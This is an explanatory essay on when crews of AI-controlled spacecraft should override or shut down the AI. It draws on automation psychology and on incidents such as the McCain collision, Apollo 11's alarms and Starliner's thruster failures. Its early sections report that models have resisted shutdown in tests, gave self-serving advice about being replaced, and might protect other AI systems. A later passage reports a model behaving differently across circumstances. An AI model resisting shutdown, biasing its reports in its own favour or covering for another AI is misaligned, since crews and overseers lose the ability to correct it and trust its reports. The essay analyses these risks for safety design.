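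Another approach is to make accepting shutdown a goal in itself. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference and keeping the switch usable above truthfulness, avoiding side effects and completing the task. No success at the task could then compensate for resisting shutdown, and Nayebi proves that this works even when the AI has private information. The proof applies to an AI that has these priorities, so engineers would still need to establish that a trained model has them. Such an AI would also obey a mistaken shutdown order, so the crew's safety would depend more on knowing when to order a shutdown.

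Researchers have also tried training AI to be indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad warns that this can make the AI less useful. In a simple game, an indifferent agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even when the longer one offers far more coins. A ship's AI trained this way might neglect the power supply that it and the crew depend on.

### Why the AI's own advice is not enough

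Thorstad reports that some models in recent tests resisted when told they would be shut down, although clear instructions and reasons usually reduced or ended the resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) points out that such behaviour does not prove that a model has a motive to preserve itself. Resistance would still be dangerous for a crew, whatever caused it.

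An AI that doesn't resist shutdown could still give wrong advice about it. The flaw that made it misread a sensor might also prevent it from detecting the mistake. Its advice might also be biased in its own favour. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models invented drawbacks to being replaced by other software, but dismissed equivalent drawbacks when they themselves were the proposed replacement. A commander could get similarly one-sided advice about the risks of switching to a backup.

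The alarm example shows how little such advice may help. After the first alarm, the chance of a fault was 16%. Suppose a sound AI has a 99% chance of reporting that it is working properly, and a faulty one has a 90% chance. That report would reduce the chance of a fault only to about 15%, still well above the 9.5% threshold for shutdown. If a second alarm had stayed silent, the chance would have fallen to 1%.

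If the AI reported a fault in itself, that would be much stronger evidence. On the same figures, a faulty AI is ten times as likely as a sound one to report a problem, so such a report would raise the chance of a fault from 16% to about 66%. The crew should take the AI's reports of its own faults seriously, but they need other evidence before accepting its report that it is sound.

That evidence should come from something the AI cannot alter, such as separate sensors, a simple monitor or the crew's own observations. Another AI might give biased evidence, even if it did not share the flaw, because it might act to preserve the first. Researchers have begun to study such cases.

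## How people misjudge automation, and what psychologists contribute

An override protects a crew only if they notice when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. The override inequality depends on how often they do each. Psychologists have studied how people fail at both, mostly with pilots, drivers and volunteers in simulators. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". It uses "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without considering the people who will have to supervise the result.

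### Trusting the machine too much

Complacency is a failure of attention, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right. For example, a crew might miss carbon dioxide building up because the AI had raised no alarm. If they saw the high reading but still accepted the AI's mistaken diagnosis of a broken sensor, that would be automation bias, a failure of judgement in which people follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

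*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on complacency with 40 volunteers. In the first, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges for faults. They had to catch any fault that the software missed. They caught about a third of these when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it rose and fell every ten minutes. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently.

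If an AI ran a ship well for months, the crew would be prone to monitor it poorly, because its performance would be steady and they would have other work. Trainers could stage faults without warning so that the crew did not get used to the AI always being right. During a docking or an engine burn, the commander could also assign one person solely to watch the AI.

Doctors working with a language model have shown automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. Both groups could consult advice from the model, but the researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with correct advice. All the doctors had taken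 a course in using AI, which did not make them immune to the bias. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

Even people who know they must take over may be slow to do it. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took back control from a self-driving car when prompted, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower and less consistent when they had been busy with something else. In 26 seconds, a ship approaching a station at 0.4 metres per second would travel about 10 metres.

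Those drivers had been passive only for minutes, and the car signalled when they needed to act. In 1995, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed without the crew realising it. They had ample time to find the failure, but they let the ship sail off course for a day or more, until it ran aground. We cannot tell from a single accident how often crews miss such failures.

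### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Distrust of automation can also kill people. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, discusses a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 US service members and why the crew were reluctant to use the automation. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of such reluctance. If most alarms are false, as with the faulty AI in the previous section, a crew may learn to ignore the few that are real.

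On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, false alarms led the captain to give up a safeguard. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica in 2019, reported that the ship's touch-screen navigation system issued alerts 63 times in August 2017. Most concerned the steering, and the crew fixed most of them quickly, often by restarting the system. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the automated functions in crowded water, so before dawn on August 21, as the ship approached Singapore, he ordered the crew to put the system into backup manual mode.

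This gave him more direct control but made it easier to transfer steering between stations by accident. In normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering passed from one to the other. In backup mode, any station could take over steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

At 5:19 a.m. Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. The helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current, according to Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*. Sanchez told the sailor at the next station to take over the speed. During the change, somebody accidentally moved the steering to that station as well. Nobody was now correcting for the current, and the ship began to turn left.

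| Time | What the crew believed or did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | The station next to him has it |
| The next two minutes | Officers look for a steering fault, and one orders the ship to slow down | Only the left propeller slows, which turns the ship further left |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the rear steering station press an emergency button to take control | The button works |
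| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge presses the button there, thinking it sends control to the rear | It brings control back to the bridge |
| 5:23:27 | The rear station regains control and steers right | The ship is too close to a tanker to avoid it |
| 5:23:58 | | The tanker hits the destroyer's left side |

Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering had worked throughout. Both stations displayed the name of the station in control, but in a small box, with text only slightly larger than that of a typical letter. Months of steering alerts had also made a steering fault seem the obvious explanation, which may be why the officers overlooked the propellers.

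The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed the Navy's weak oversight for insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge (*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, 2019). It also concluded that changing the set-up of the controls so close to other ships had increased the risk. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching sailors to use the system had received at most an hour of instruction.

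PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* includes the investigators' finding that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the emergency button at the main control console when they first thought they had lost steering. The ship had a working override, but many of the crew misunderstood what it did. On a spacecraft, a large display should show whether the AI, the backup or a person controls each system, and the crew should practise transferring control until they know without thinking who will get it.

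The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that sailors had overwhelmingly preferred them in fleet surveys, and that Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex". The Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over seven years. It also told captains to give steering and speed to separate sailors whenever they used the touchscreen system, as Sanchez had tried to do, and later required them to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

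The safety board recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, because the computer's safeguards would have prevented the accidental transfer. Sanchez's complaint about the alarms was reasonable, but his remedy removed a protection he did not know he needed. A commander who restricts an unreliable AI could make the same mistake unless the crew has a list of the safeguards each restriction turns off.

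### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force has accepted the opposite arrangement on its F-16 fighters, where software may take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Pilots may be disoriented or may have lost consciousness in a tight turn. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

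The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the system rescued a student who had passed out in a turn and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground.

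Choosing when the system should act was difficult, because stepping in too early would interfere with low flying and combat. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the developers did it. Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety. From this, the developers found the point after which a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. They could also calculate the last point at which the aircraft's hardest climb would just clear the ground. The system has to act in the time between these two points, which is called the "nuisance budget".

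The designers ranked three rules for the system: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because healthy pilots would lose trust in a system that endangered or annoyed them, and they can turn it off. They can also override it, according to the *Auto GCAS* page published by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. As the aircraft nears the point of recovery, two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other, so the pilot can see that the system is about to act. The crew of the McCain had no comparable warning that the steering was about to move.

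Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the totals come from different dates. The Air Force reviews each claimed rescue before confirming it, which can take three months, Asia Times reported. These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in 2026.

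Even so, the evidence supports only a narrow kind of automatic control. Auto GCAS deals with one measurable danger, uses one manoeuvre that pilots already know, and keeps control only briefly. A spacecraft could use something similar to stop a crew member from steering into a station. Letting an AI overrule the crew about a suspected fire or a contaminated air supply would be much harder to justify, because the AI could not check its judgement against a map.

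### Choosing crews and judging whether they are fit to decide

Psychologists contribute long before an emergency. At NASA, psychologists and psychiatrists assess astronaut applicants, but a selection board makes the choice. Psychologists also help design training, where instructors can see whether crew members accept a bad recommendation or switch off a good system. Selection has limits. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but that individual differences make its use hard to predict. A candidate who judges an AI well in a simulator may judge it badly when frightened, or after six months of seeing it work.

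Psychologists also help judge whether people are fit to make a decision. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reviews the strains of long flights, including isolation, confinement, monotony, fatigue and disrupted sleep. Some of these are measurable. In a common test of alertness, a person presses a button each time a signal appears, and the tester counts the slow responses, usually those over half a second. A poor result is a good reason to have someone else watch the AI, but even a person who does well may not understand what the AI is doing.

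The McCain's sailors were acutely fatigued, especially the one who had been given the speed control, and the safety board found that this had affected their response. After the ship's collision and another that summer, the Navy told captains to ensure seven hours of sleep and to limit workdays to 12 hours. According to *Navy Readiness* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, a 2020 survey suggested that only 14% of officers got that much sleep on deployment and 67% got five hours or less. The Navy then made its policy stricter, but in January 2026 it still did not expect to have a plan for funding and introducing a system to manage fatigue until September 2027.

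The Navy's experience shows that expert advice can achieve little when ships have too few people. GAO found that crews were 15% below the required number in September 2020, so a captain who sent a tired sailor to bed might have had nobody to take the watch. A spacecraft with a crew of four would have the same problem. Before launch, planners would need to decide who takes over when the person supervising the AI is too tired, and whether to postpone any manoeuvre that can wait.

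Psychologists generally advise on fitness but do not make the final decision. In mission control, a doctor called the flight surgeon brings concerns about the crew's health to the flight director. Neither a flight surgeon nor a psychologist can remove a NASA commander on their own authority. This makes sense because removing a commander may be more dangerous than leaving a tired one in place, and a psychologist cannot judge the state of the ship. But a manager under pressure can ignore advice. A flight rule that barred anyone who had been awake for, say, 20 hours from overriding the AI alone would be harder to ignore.

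### Testing whether trust matches reliability

People should trust an AI about as much as its record justifies. Psychologists can test whether a crew does this by running simulations, some with a sound AI and some with a faulty one, and counting how often the crew makes each kind of mistake. The results would replace some of the invented probabilities in the previous section, but they would still be uncertain, because a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong and is not in danger.

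Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in Auto GCAS and found that its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most. Its reliability, the arrows on the display and the familiar manoeuvre also helped. Their trust was a considerable change, because pilots in general had met the system with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI. But the 15 were experts who had flown with it extensively, and ordinary pilots might take longer to trust it. Lyons and colleagues also warned that pilots could trust the system too much and fly more recklessly because they expected it to save them.

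Crews' preferences about AI are a separate matter from their safety. Anderson invited 123 people to take a survey, and 25 replied, most of them with experience as astronauts or in simulated space missions. None wanted an AI to make decisions entirely by itself, and they considered it essential that an override always be available. They also accepted very little risk from AI in life support and navigation. With so few volunteers, the survey is weak evidence about astronauts as a whole, but it suggests that a crew might refuse to use an AI without an override. Designers would have to consider this even if their calculations favoured leaving the override out.

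Crews in a fleet must also decide whether an AI failure on one ship should change how much they trust the AI on the others. Researchers had fighter pilots work with several drones, one of them unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that the unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not reduce their trust in the rest. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this was a single study and needed to be replicated. The pilots' response was sensible if the drones' faults were independent, but it could be dangerous with identical copies of one AI, which may share a fault. Crews might therefore need instructions to be more suspicious than they naturally would be.

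This work, too, has mostly been advisory. When Lyons and others began studying pilots who used Auto GCAS in service, he said they hoped to give the Air Force recommendations, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Advice has more effect when engineers build it into the machine. The developers of Auto GCAS, for example, turned pilots' judgments of what counted as a nuisance into a software limit that applied on every flight.

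Evidence about human limits can determine whether a system gets built. The Air Force halted work on Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of how it interpreted its accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, added the missing flying hours to the data and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because people reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. His analysis helped persuade the Air Force to install the system, although he had no power to order it.

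### Assessing the AI as well as the crew

Mental health specialists have recently begun to assess AI models themselves. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a report, called a system card, on how it tested Claude Mythos Preview and what it found. Its chapter on model welfare considers whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter for its own sake. The chapter includes an external assessment by a clinical psychiatrist and a separate contribution from Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare. Psychiatrists are medical doctors, not psychologists, but the two professions share methods such as the clinical interview.

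The work has some bearing on safety, because a model that behaved as if distressed might also act against its users' wishes. A clinician might notice that a ship's AI evaded questions about its mistakes, or that it described itself differently from one conversation to the next. Engineers could then test whether it behaved the same way when it controlled equipment.

There are good reasons not to treat such an assessment as proof of fitness. Clinicians developed their methods for people, and nobody has shown that a model's answers in an interview predict how it will run a life support system. A model has also learned from human writing, so it may be able to imitate a healthy answer. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary from June 2026, reports that Mythos Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that the company's welfare assessments could not be trusted. It adds that a later model, Opus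 4.8, behaved very differently with people in different circumstances. A calm interview on the ground might therefore reveal little about how the same AI would behave during a cabin leak.

An outside clinician in this role has no vote on whether the company releases the model. On a crewed ship, a psychologist's findings about the AI should likewise go to the engineers and the flight director as one piece of evidence. The findings could justify further tests or a temporary restriction, but a reassuring interview should not outweigh sensor data that shows the AI making mistakes.

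## How a decision is made within minutes

If an AI goes wrong during a docking or a landing, the crew and mission control must notice the problem, diagnose it, find the flight rule that covers it, get authority to act, act, and check that the action worked. People have been through these steps several times with conventional automation. They sometimes left a computer in control despite its alarms, and at other times bypassed a computer that was acting as a safeguard.

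### Fitting the steps into the time available

Let *T* be the time between the start of a fault and the last moment when anyone can still prevent the harm. If each step is measured in seconds, people can deal with the fault only if

notice + diagnose + find the rule + get authority + act + check < *T*.

The check belongs in the sum because the first action may fail, and the crew then need time to try another.

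Suppose an AI starts steering a ship towards a station, and the crew must start braking within 120 seconds to avoid a collision. The times below are invented.

| Step | Seconds if the crew decide everything on the spot | Seconds if they prepared before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 10 |
| Diagnose | 60 | 25 |
| Find the rule | 20 | 5 |
| Get authority | 30 | 0 |
| Act | 5 | 5 |
| Check | 10 | 10 |
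| Total | 135 | 55 |

The unprepared crew are 15 seconds too slow, although they make no mistakes. The prepared crew diagnose faster because they only have to recognise a symptom on a list, and they already have permission to act. They finish with 65 seconds left, enough for a second attempt.

A crew can also act first and diagnose afterwards if the action is safe whatever the cause. Or they can increase *T* by stopping the ship at a safe distance, which is possible near a station but not halfway through a landing.

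### Why most of the deciding happens before launch

Flight rules save time by settling in advance what to do and who may do it. In a NASA study of the Apollo programme's rules, Keyser warned that failing to act because nobody knew who was responsible "can be just as disastrous as the wrong action". Rules written beforehand gave controllers a prompt and accurate response to 80% of Apollo's in-flight failures.

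NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969), written for Apollo 11, calls its rules "preplanned decisions". Many of them are set out in four columns: the failure, the phase of flight, the ruling, and the instrument readings that confirm the failure. For example, if two of the five engines on the rocket's second stage failed, the flight continued unless the rocket strayed too far from the direction its computer had commanded. In that case, controllers were to request an abort. They could apply this rule without knowing why the engines had failed.

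Rules for a controlling AI could have the same columns. These are invented examples.

| What happens | Phase | Ruling | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI restarts once and the ship stays on course | Any | Keep it | Position from a sensor the AI does not control |
| The AI and a separate sensor disagree about speed | Docking, more than 200 metres away | Stop approaching, then diagnose | One clear disagreement |
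| The AI and a separate sensor disagree about speed | Docking, less than 20 metres away | Switch to the backup and back away | One clear disagreement |
| The AI closes an air valve for no reason the crew can confirm | Quiet flight | Remove its access to the air system and call the flight director | Valve position and cabin pressure |

These rules are based on symptoms because a learned system may fail in ways its developers never listed. A crew can see that the ship is off course even if nobody can explain the AI's reasoning.

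Under the Apollo rules, if readings on the spacecraft and on the ground disagreed, controllers were normally to trust the spacecraft's. That would be a poor rule for a ship controlled by an AI, unless some of the ship's instruments bypassed the AI. Where possible, controllers also needed independent indications of a failure before they asked a crew to abort. An abort is dangerous and usually ends the mission, so it made sense to require more evidence for it than for closing a valve.

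No set of rules covers everything. About a fifth of Apollo's failures needed something other than a prepared response, and a rule can also be wrong for the situation. NASA therefore let the commander do whatever he considered essential for the crew's safety, and let the flight director take any action within his area of responsibility that was needed for the best conduct of the mission.

A flight director who departs from a rule during a flight is granting a waiver without the months of review that come before a design requirement is waived. The decision is easier if the rule includes its reason. For example, a flight director who knows that a rule exists to prevent a collision can judge whether a collision is still the greatest danger.

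### Apollo 11 keeps its computer

On July 20, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about five minutes into their final descent to the Moon when their guidance computer raised a 1202 alarm, which they had not seen in training. About seven and a half minutes remained before the planned touchdown, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*.

In Houston, the guidance officer, Steve Bales, consulted Jack Garman, a computer specialist supporting him from another room. According to NASA, Garman had a list of the alarms and knew at once that this one meant a temporary overload. Bales told the flight director, Gene Kranz, that the landing could continue, and the crew had their answer within about half a minute of the alarm.

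They were that fast because of a failure in training. On July 5, simulation supervisor Richard Koos had triggered a similar alarm, 1201, in a practice landing. Bales could not work out what it meant and aborted. Koos criticised him and Kranz for it and put the team through four more hours of training on alarms the next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. Kranz then ordered his team to write down every possible computer alarm, as Garman recalled in Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*. Bales and Garman sorted the alarms into those that required an abort and those they could ignore. Garman's handwritten sheet was stapled into the manual at the last minute, according to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019).

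The overload came from a radar that the crew did not need for landing. With its switch in the position given in the crew's checklist, the radar's electronics sent the computer a stream of meaningless signals. Two counters each received up to 6,400 signals a second, and each signal took 11.72 millionths of a second to process. The share of computing time lost was therefore

2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

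Programmers designed the Apollo 11 landing software to tolerate losing about 10% of the computer's time, according to *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969), a letter they sent NASA two weeks after the landing. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) puts the actual loss at about 13%, more than the software could tolerate.

Every two seconds the computer started a job that calculated the lander's position and steering. Because of the lost time, one of these jobs was sometimes still running when the next was due. Each unfinished job took up some of the computer's tiny memory. When no space was left for a new one, the computer raised the alarm, cleared all its jobs and restarted only those the programmers had marked as essential. Adler (1998), one of the software's programmers, explains in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that controllers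 knew the mission could go on because his laboratory had tested these restarts extensively.

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory decided against letting the computer drop its lowest-priority job whenever it ran out of space, because that job might still be crucial and the computer should not decide to abandon it. An overloaded AI would present the same problem. Its designers could decide before launch which functions it must never drop, so that it would not have to judge their importance during an emergency.

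The crew and controllers also reduced the computer's load. The first two alarms each came 10 to 12 seconds after the crew called up an extra display of landing data. Aldrin noticed the connection, and Houston offered to watch the data for him. This was a mild restriction, because people took over one small task while the computer kept steering.

Bales's decision was less certain than the list makes it seem. A temporary overload was harmless, but a permanent one would have been very dangerous, and nobody in Houston knew what was causing it. Science Focus' *Apollo 11 Space Mission* quotes Bales as later saying that his judgement was "based more on instinct than hard facts", and states that the safety rules required him to call off the landing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Garman's list. Most likely, the alarm alone was no reason to abort under Garman's list, but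 Bales still had to judge whether the computer was working well enough. He had good evidence that it was, since it was still giving the crew reliable speed and height.

Luck also helped. Three more alarms came within 42 seconds of one another when the lander was below 5,000 feet (1,500 metres), and the computer recovered each time. Some engineers had known how the radar behaved and others had known what a 15% loss would do, but, in the laboratory's words, they "never got together". The simulation on July 5 tested the right kind of alarm by chance, since its designers did not know about the radar fault either. Eyles describes a second, less famous problem on the same descent that triggered no alarm. The engine's thrust fluctuated because the software controlling the throttle was only just stable.

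### A Shuttle crew switches off a protection

Apollo's controllers had to decide whether to trust a computer that reported a problem with itself. On July 29, 1985, during Shuttle flight STS-51-F, controllers had to deal with a computer that was ready to shut down an engine because it had detected trouble there.

Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had temperature sensors on its high-pressure fuel pump. If the readings went over a limit, the engine's computer shut the engine down to keep it from breaking apart. About three and a half minutes after Challenger's launch, one of the two sensors on the centre engine failed. The other failed about two minutes later with a false high reading, and the computer shut down a healthy engine. By then Challenger was high and fast enough to reach orbit on its other two engines, though the orbit was lower than planned.

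At about eight minutes, a sensor on the right engine failed as well, and the remaining one read close to the limit. Losing a second engine could have killed the crew. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, quickly recommended that the crew inhibit the limits. The flight director's team passed this on, and the crew used a cockpit switch that stopped the computers from shutting down an engine based on such readings. Challenger reached orbit and completed its mission.

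Howard did not have time to prove that the sensor was wrong. She did have strong evidence, because the same kind of sensor had just failed on another engine. The consequences of a mistake had also changed. Suppose an engine that was really overheating had a 90% chance of destroying the ship if it kept running, while shutting it down had a 50% chance of killing the crew because only one engine would be left. If *q* is the chance that the overheating was real, it was safer to keep the engine running when

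0.9*q* < 0.5,

or when *q* was below about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why she could act without being sure. With all three engines running, losing one might carry a risk of only 2%. The crew should then accept the shutdown if there was more than about a 2% chance that the overheating was real.

An automatic limit can therefore be right at one moment and wrong a few minutes later, after another failure. This could also happen with a monitor that shuts down a ship's AI whenever the AI exceeds some limit. If the backup has already failed, the crew may need to switch the monitor off. They need a control that switches off only the monitor, as Challenger's crew had, because they still depend on the computers for everything else.

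If Challenger's centre engine had shut down somewhat earlier, the crew would have had to attempt an emergency landing across the Atlantic. The switch worked only because somebody who understood the engines was watching them and spoke up quickly. An automatic system with the same two bad sensors would have had no basis for rejecting their readings.

### The station's crew withdraws before anyone knows why

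Ammonia, which is poisonous, cools the outside of the International Space Station. Heat exchangers move heat from the water that cools the cabin to the ammonia, so a leak inside one could push ammonia into the cabin air. On January 14, 2015, an alarm warned of such a leak in a module called Node 2.

Software stopped the ventilation between modules to keep any ammonia from spreading. The crew shut themselves in the Russian part of the station and waited for most of the day. Controllers diagnosed the problem only after these precautions were in place. The other signs they expected from a leak were missing, and they traced the alarm to a false reading from one of the computers that relay data between equipment and the station's main systems. Restarting that computer cleared the alarm, and measurements found no ammonia in the air, according to Lopez-Francos and colleagues.

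The response was reasonable even though the alarm was false. Stopping the fans takes seconds and is easy to reverse, whereas a crew that waited for a diagnosis during a real leak might breathe the gas before the diagnosis was finished. Software could safely take the first step because the action was simple, prepared in advance and suitable whether or not the leak was real. People could then take hours to diagnose the problem.

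A ship with a controlling AI could use the same order. If the AI reported a poisonous leak, conventional software could close the vents and the crew could withdraw before anyone decided whether to believe the AI. If the AI itself seemed faulty, the crew could cut its access to the engines and investigate afterwards. Cutting that access is safe only when the ship will not need its engines soon, so the rule would have to specify the phases of flight in which it is allowed.

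The last step, checking, needed special care because a clean reading at one point does not prove that the whole cabin is safe. Lopez-Francos and colleagues note this in their plan for a similar alarm on the way to Mars. Their system also distinguishes between a reading of no ammonia and a missing reading, which a hurried crew, or an AI summarising the data for them, could easily confuse.

The crew could shelter in the Russian section, which does not use ammonia for cooling and had Soyuz capsules docked to take people home. On a small ship with a single cabin, they might have had only masks.

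### Starliner loses its thrusters

Starliner's approach to the station on June 6, 2024, required more decisions than any of these emergencies. The capsule was carrying its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Boeing had hired NASA's Mission Control to fly it, so its flight director, Ed Van Cise, worked in the same building as the flight director for the station.

Starliner had 28 small steering thrusters in four groups around its rear section. The day before, controllers had disabled six of them by closing valves to slow helium leaks. They reopened the valves for the approach so that all available thrusters would have pressure, according to CBS News' *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with space station after challenging rendezvous* (2024).

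The ship's software then began to switch thrusters off because they were not performing as expected. Berger's *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with the two astronauts. Wilmore took manual control about 260 metres from the station. After the ship lost a second thruster, it could withstand only one more failure before he risked losing full control. Wilmore knew that the flight rules now required Starliner to leave, but he did not know that the flight directors were already discussing a waiver.

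The third failure used up that margin, and the fourth cost Wilmore full control. All four failed thrusters pointed backwards, so Starliner could no longer move forward. He could still turn the ship, but only sluggishly. It was slightly below the station, in an orbit that would gradually carry it away. He doubted the ship could get home: "I'm thinking we probably can't." The thrusters he needed for docking also had to point the ship for its return to Earth.

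The flight directors waived the rule. Starliner stayed near the station while controllers tried to get its thrusters back.

The rule had a sound purpose, since a ship that cannot steer might hit the station, where seven people were living. The waiver exposed them to some of that danger to help two others. Vincent LaCourt, a station flight director, helped make the decision, which mattered because he was responsible for the seven. If different companies had controlled the ship and the station, they would have had to agree on the waiver within minutes.

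The later investigation supported the decision. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, its report concluded that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have worsened the thruster problems and created a "higher risk to loss of life". NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules, but that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not come back (NASASpaceflight, 2026). He was right to separate the decision from its outcome. The waiver was reasonable given what the flight directors knew at the time, and would have been even if the docking had failed.

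An AI could have made the waiver harder to use. Starliner's automation steered by keeping its cameras on the station, and Williams feared that if the nose drifted too far, the system would abort the approach by itself. That would have sent a damaged ship away from the only refuge within reach. People can waive a rule by talking to one another, but if the rule is also built into an AI, someone has to change the AI's instructions too. The flight director would need a quick, well-tested command to do this, and the crew would need to see that it had worked.

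### Letting go of the controls

Van Cise's team decided to reset the failed thrusters, much as one restarts a computer. This meant Wilmore had to take his hands off the controls while the ship was drifting. He had spent decades learning to fly this kind of approach and did not want to let go. When the ship seemed stable enough, he called "Hands off." Controllers immediately sent commands that overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters it had switched off.

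Two of the four thrusters came back, and then a fifth failed. Wilmore had regained some margin just in time. He told Berger he had no idea what would have happened if the fifth had failed while the other four were still off. He let go of the controls again for a second reset, which left only one thruster out.

The live log in *Following thruster loss, Starliner arrives at the ISS* (Edwards, 2024) shows roughly how long all this took, though she posted some events a little after they happened.

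| Time in Florida | What Edwards reported |
|---|---|
| 11:15 a.m. | Starliner is lined up with the station, and teams are working on a thruster problem |
| 11:38 | The crew is flying by hand and reports on a test firing |
| 12:00 p.m. | Two thrusters are still out, and NASA gives up the 12:15 docking |
| 12:12 | Teams are trying to return the ship to automatic control |
| 12:19 | Starliner is moving out to 250 metres |
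| 12:50 | It enters the zone within 200 metres of the station |
| 1:16 | It waits 10 metres away for better light |
| 1:31 | Houston approves the final approach |
| 1:34 | Starliner docks |

So the emergency lasted about two hours, although some of the decisions within it took only moments. Wilmore's flying kept the ship near the station and gave the controllers time to test thrusters one by one, time that Armstrong and Aldrin did not have.

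The waiver seems to have mattered most during this wait, because it gave the flight directors time to restore the thrusters that the rule required. By the time Starliner began its final approach, it again had enough working thrusters to meet the docking requirement, according to NASA's summary that day.

They did so with an incomplete diagnosis. That evening Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, said the thrusters had "worked great" and blamed the software settings for when to switch them off, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing's Starliner CFT Docks with ISS Despite Thruster Issues* (2024). The investigators later found probable physical causes, SpaceQ (2026) reported: some propellant had turned to vapour before reaching the thrusters, and Teflon parts in the valves had deformed and restricted the flow. The automatic system had also fired the thrusters a lot, but Wilmore's manual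 flying did not specifically contribute.

The software had therefore detected a real problem, but its response could have stranded the crew, because a weak thruster is better than none when too few are left. The test firings were a good way to decide which thrusters to use again because they showed whether each one could still push, though not how long it would keep working. Controllers who override an AI's judgement that a part has failed should likewise test the part if they can, and plan for the possibility that the AI is partly right.

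### Giving control back

With four thrusters restored, Mission Control asked Wilmore to return the ship to automatic control. He was apprehensive because he might not be able to get manual control back if the automation failed again. In simulations before the flight, he had warned the flight directors that he might refuse to hand over a ship he was flying successfully, and they had understood. He judged that losing one thruster was acceptable and gave control back. The automation flew the last part of the approach and docked the ship.

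His hesitation was sensible, because if the software had switched off the same thrusters again close to the station, he would have had less room to recover. But flying a sluggish ship to the docking port by hand was also dangerous, and the automation had been designed and tested for that task. A commander deciding whether to trust an AI again would have to weigh the same two risks, and the decision would be easier with a control that let the commander take back the ship at once.

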